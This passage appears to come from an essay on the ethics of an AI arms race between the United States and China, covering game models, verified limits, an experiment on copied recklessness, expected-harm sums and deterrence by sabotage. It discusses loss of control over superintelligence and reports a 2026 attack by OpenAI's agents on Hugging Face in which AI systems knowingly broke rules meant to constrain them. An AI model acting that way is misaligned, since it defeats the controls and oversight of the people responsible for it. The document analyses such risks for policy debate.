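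The last change turns the game into a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can give up and catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a hare, and gives up only if he expects the other to. Similarly, A now prefers mutual restraint (5) to winning the race (3), and races only if it fears that B will. If the chance that B races is *p*, A can expect 5(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3(1 − *p*) + *p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is below two-thirds. The exact figure means little, since the numbers are only meant to rank the results, but A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B, which it did not in the first game.

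The most important question is therefore whether restraint is worth 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise it from 3 because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the risks. Someone who expects China to cheat on any agreement will not accept the higher value. They decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, because they think nobody is in that position. They add that if a race between two countries would probably end in human extinction, racing could be worse for A than losing. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever B did.

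### War, loss of control and power at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) derives the same kind of game from the beliefs of people who want to race. The paper assumes that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other army, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

On these assumptions, China would see an American superintelligence project much as Americans would see a Chinese one. If it could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, but the argument assumes that governments do. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would be too big to hide. China might also expect to win the race, but then it would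 be close and the United States could lose.

If the United States got through this period, it would have a system powerful enough to defeat the armies of the great powers, and losing control of that system would threaten the United States too. For a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve so quickly that other countries could not keep up, and developers are most likely to lose control during such rapid improvement. Even if they kept control, the race could end American democracy, which it was meant to protect, because the few people in charge of the system might have more power than courts and elections could check.

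Supporters of racing cannot easily answer this argument. They could say that AI will bring only an ordinary advantage, like a better fighter aircraft, which would make war and loss of control less likely. But then losing the race would not be a catastrophe, and the case for dropping safeguards would be much weaker.

The prediction of war is the weakest part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it, and that it's hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computer research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

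### Are verified limits available?

Racing is necessary only if no alternative would work, and the obvious alternative is an agreement that lets each country check that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI and would not be integrated into the economy. That separation is hard to believe in given the present industry, where the companies that sell chatbots also train the most advanced models.

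The physical equipment gives more reason for hope, because training a leading model still takes very large data centres, which are difficult to hide. But inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and there are few detailed proposals for punishing a country that cheats. As methods improve, developers will also need fewer chips, so an agreement based on counting them would become less reliable each year. Rendall and colleagues therefore doubt that limits could last indefinitely, and they see more promise in joint work on safety.

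No such agreement between the two countries is in force. In the declaration governments made at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the only binding promise was to meet again. Abiri blames this partly on the race itself, since each side fears that a strict rule would restrain it more than its rival. So verified limits are not ready for use, but governments have not shown that such limits are impossible. As with Fermi and Rabi's proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb, a serious offer could fail with little loss.

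Some alternatives do not need China's consent. A government can require the same safeguards of all its own companies, which would largely end the race between them. It can also give away safety research, since no country would gain from a rival losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because it gained nothing from an accidental Soviet launch.

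### Does recklessness spread?

The test of containment is whether one developer could relax its safeguards without others doing the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a simple version of this question. They paired members of the public online, with each person playing a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 points rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

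The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely he was to suffer a setback and lose everything he had earned in the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. In the 60 per cent version, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

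Fernández Domingos and Han had announced two predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The 10 per cent version came later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether people took more or fewer risks in it.

In a later search through 2,888 choices by 338 people, the clearest result was that people copied their opponents. When two players were roughly level in the race and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had also chosen Safe.

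The effect in the title is much less certain. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those ahead a little more likely to choose it again.

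The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people copy each other's recklessness, but weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer puts everyone at risk. The game also paid two Unsafe players twice as much per round as two Safe ones. People playing for small sums may behave very differently from a company's board. But the copying fits what governments and companies have done. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license every generative AI service, a decision Abiri links to its rivalry with the United States, and American officials cite China when they oppose new rules at home.

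### How supporters of racing reply

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead makes safety easier. A country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment, while one that is level with its rival cannot slow down without falling behind. The leading country could also use its strength to negotiate a safety agreement on good terms.

This is the best argument for racing, because it treats safety as one of the purposes of winning. But it works only if the leader stops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers do not build anything more capable than they know how to control. Tests can warn developers that they are near the limit, but this helps only if they are able to stop. A government that has spent years telling its companies to go faster may find it hard to reverse that policy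 when the warning comes. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead for safety work. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

Supporters also say that slowing AI down would slow safety research by as much, since researchers need advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also argue that many of the necessary measures are political, and that better models don't enable a parliament to pass good laws twice as fast.

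The reply that authoritarian states will ignore any limit is harder to answer. It may be true, and the American government has used it to reject proposals for a global pause. The risk that these states will cheat is a reason to insist on inspections and to refuse an agreement without them, but it does not show that a country would be safer if it dropped its own safeguards while negotiating.

### A worked example

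Suppose a country believes dropping its safeguards would cut its chance of losing to its rival by 10 percentage points. Suppose too that losing would be half as bad as a catastrophe in which AI kills most people. If the catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, losing counts as 50, so dropping the safeguards would prevent 0.10 × 50 = 5 units of expected harm from losing. Each percentage point added to the risk of catastrophe adds 1 unit of expected harm. The country should therefore drop its safeguards only if doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to that risk.

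The country could accept up to 10 added percentage points of risk if losing were as bad as the catastrophe, but only one if losing were a tenth as bad. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" because they cannot bear to lose. If losing is half as bad as the catastrophe, accepting 10 points of extra risk would be justified only if it cut the chance of losing by at least 20 points.

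A careful developer may object that its rival is more likely to cause the catastrophe, so that winning reduces the risk. The next table includes this, again with invented numbers:

| | Chance that the rival wins | Catastrophe if the rival wins | Catastrophe if we win | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We keep our safeguards | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| We drop ours | 40% | 20% | 15% | 17% |
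| The rival then drops its remaining safeguards | 50% | 25% | 15% | 20% |

Dropping the safeguards adds 4.5 percentage points of risk, just below the limit of 5. But if our own hasty system had a 16 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 15, the added risk would be 5.1 points and the answer would change. Nobody can estimate these risks to the nearest percentage point.

If the rival makes the same change, the chance of losing goes back to 50 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe is now 7.5 points higher than at the start. In practice a rival might match only part of the change, leaving some of the gain. The results on copying suggest that a government should not count on keeping all of the gain.

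The sum puts all harms on one scale, leaves out the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner, and assumes that one side wins outright. It also counts the full harm of losing even when a catastrophe follows. Without that simplification, the limit in the table would be 4 points and dropping the safeguards would no longer be worthwhile. Above all, the sum counts a risk that a country imposes on everyone as no worse than a risk it suffers. A threshold deontologist would object that billions of people in other countries have agreed to neither risk, and would want much better evidence before allowing anyone to risk their lives.

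### Could the fear of AI justify force?

People who fear extinction can use an argument of the same form. International law forbids countries from attacking each other's industry. But if a rival's data centre were about to produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, and only sabotage or missiles would stop it, perhaps a country would be justified in attacking it this once.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made a related proposal in 2025. They think each great power should deter the others from building superintelligence by threatening to disable their projects, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They fear a rival's dominance as well as extinction, so their argument rests only partly on the fear of AI, but it would permit the same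 attacks.

The claim that the AI race is an emergency passes the test of gravity more clearly than any other claim in this field. Walzer would let leaders in a supreme emergency do almost anything short of risking the destruction of humanity, which is the danger leaders in the AI race would be trying to prevent.

The probability that AI will kill everyone is very uncertain. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such an AI need not kill everyone. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it was zero. There is more evidence now. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems have knowingly broken the rules meant to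 constrain them. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not to be sure of it. As in the ticking-bomb case, multiplying a tiny probability by enough lives could justify almost anything, and the calculation for AI must also include the chance that bombing a nuclear power would start a nuclear war.

Imminence creates a practical problem because nobody can be sure that a system will improve itself rapidly until it starts to, and by then an attack may come too late. A government that feared this would want to strike early, when its evidence was weakest. But an early strike would fail the test of necessity, because there would still be time for negotiation, sanctions or inspections.

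Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an attack could only delay the danger, because destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to build better chips and models. The country under attack might also move its work to secret military sites and care less about safety there. Computer sabotage sounds less dangerous than bombing, but even powerful states have seldom managed to do severe and precise damage with it, and if it failed, only missiles would be left.

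Containment may be the most serious difficulty. A country losing the race could say that it feared extinction when it really wanted to destroy its rival's lead, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell the difference. It could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one and attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, but they are unsure whether deterrence would do more good than harm.

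On a sliding threshold, milder forms of coercion could be justified by much weaker evidence than an attack would require. Refusing to sell chips doesn't harm anyone in the way that a missile does. A country that has signed a treaty allowing inspections has little basis for objecting to them, and if it then breaks the treaty, sanctions would enforce a rule it had accepted.

The two emergency arguments also reinforce each other. If American officials say that AI will give their country permanent military superiority, they give China a reason to strike first, and a Chinese threat to strike would give Americans a reason to hurry. If the US government drops its safeguards because of a small chance of Chinese domination, it will struggle to explain why a small chance of extinction doesn't justify China bombing American data centres.
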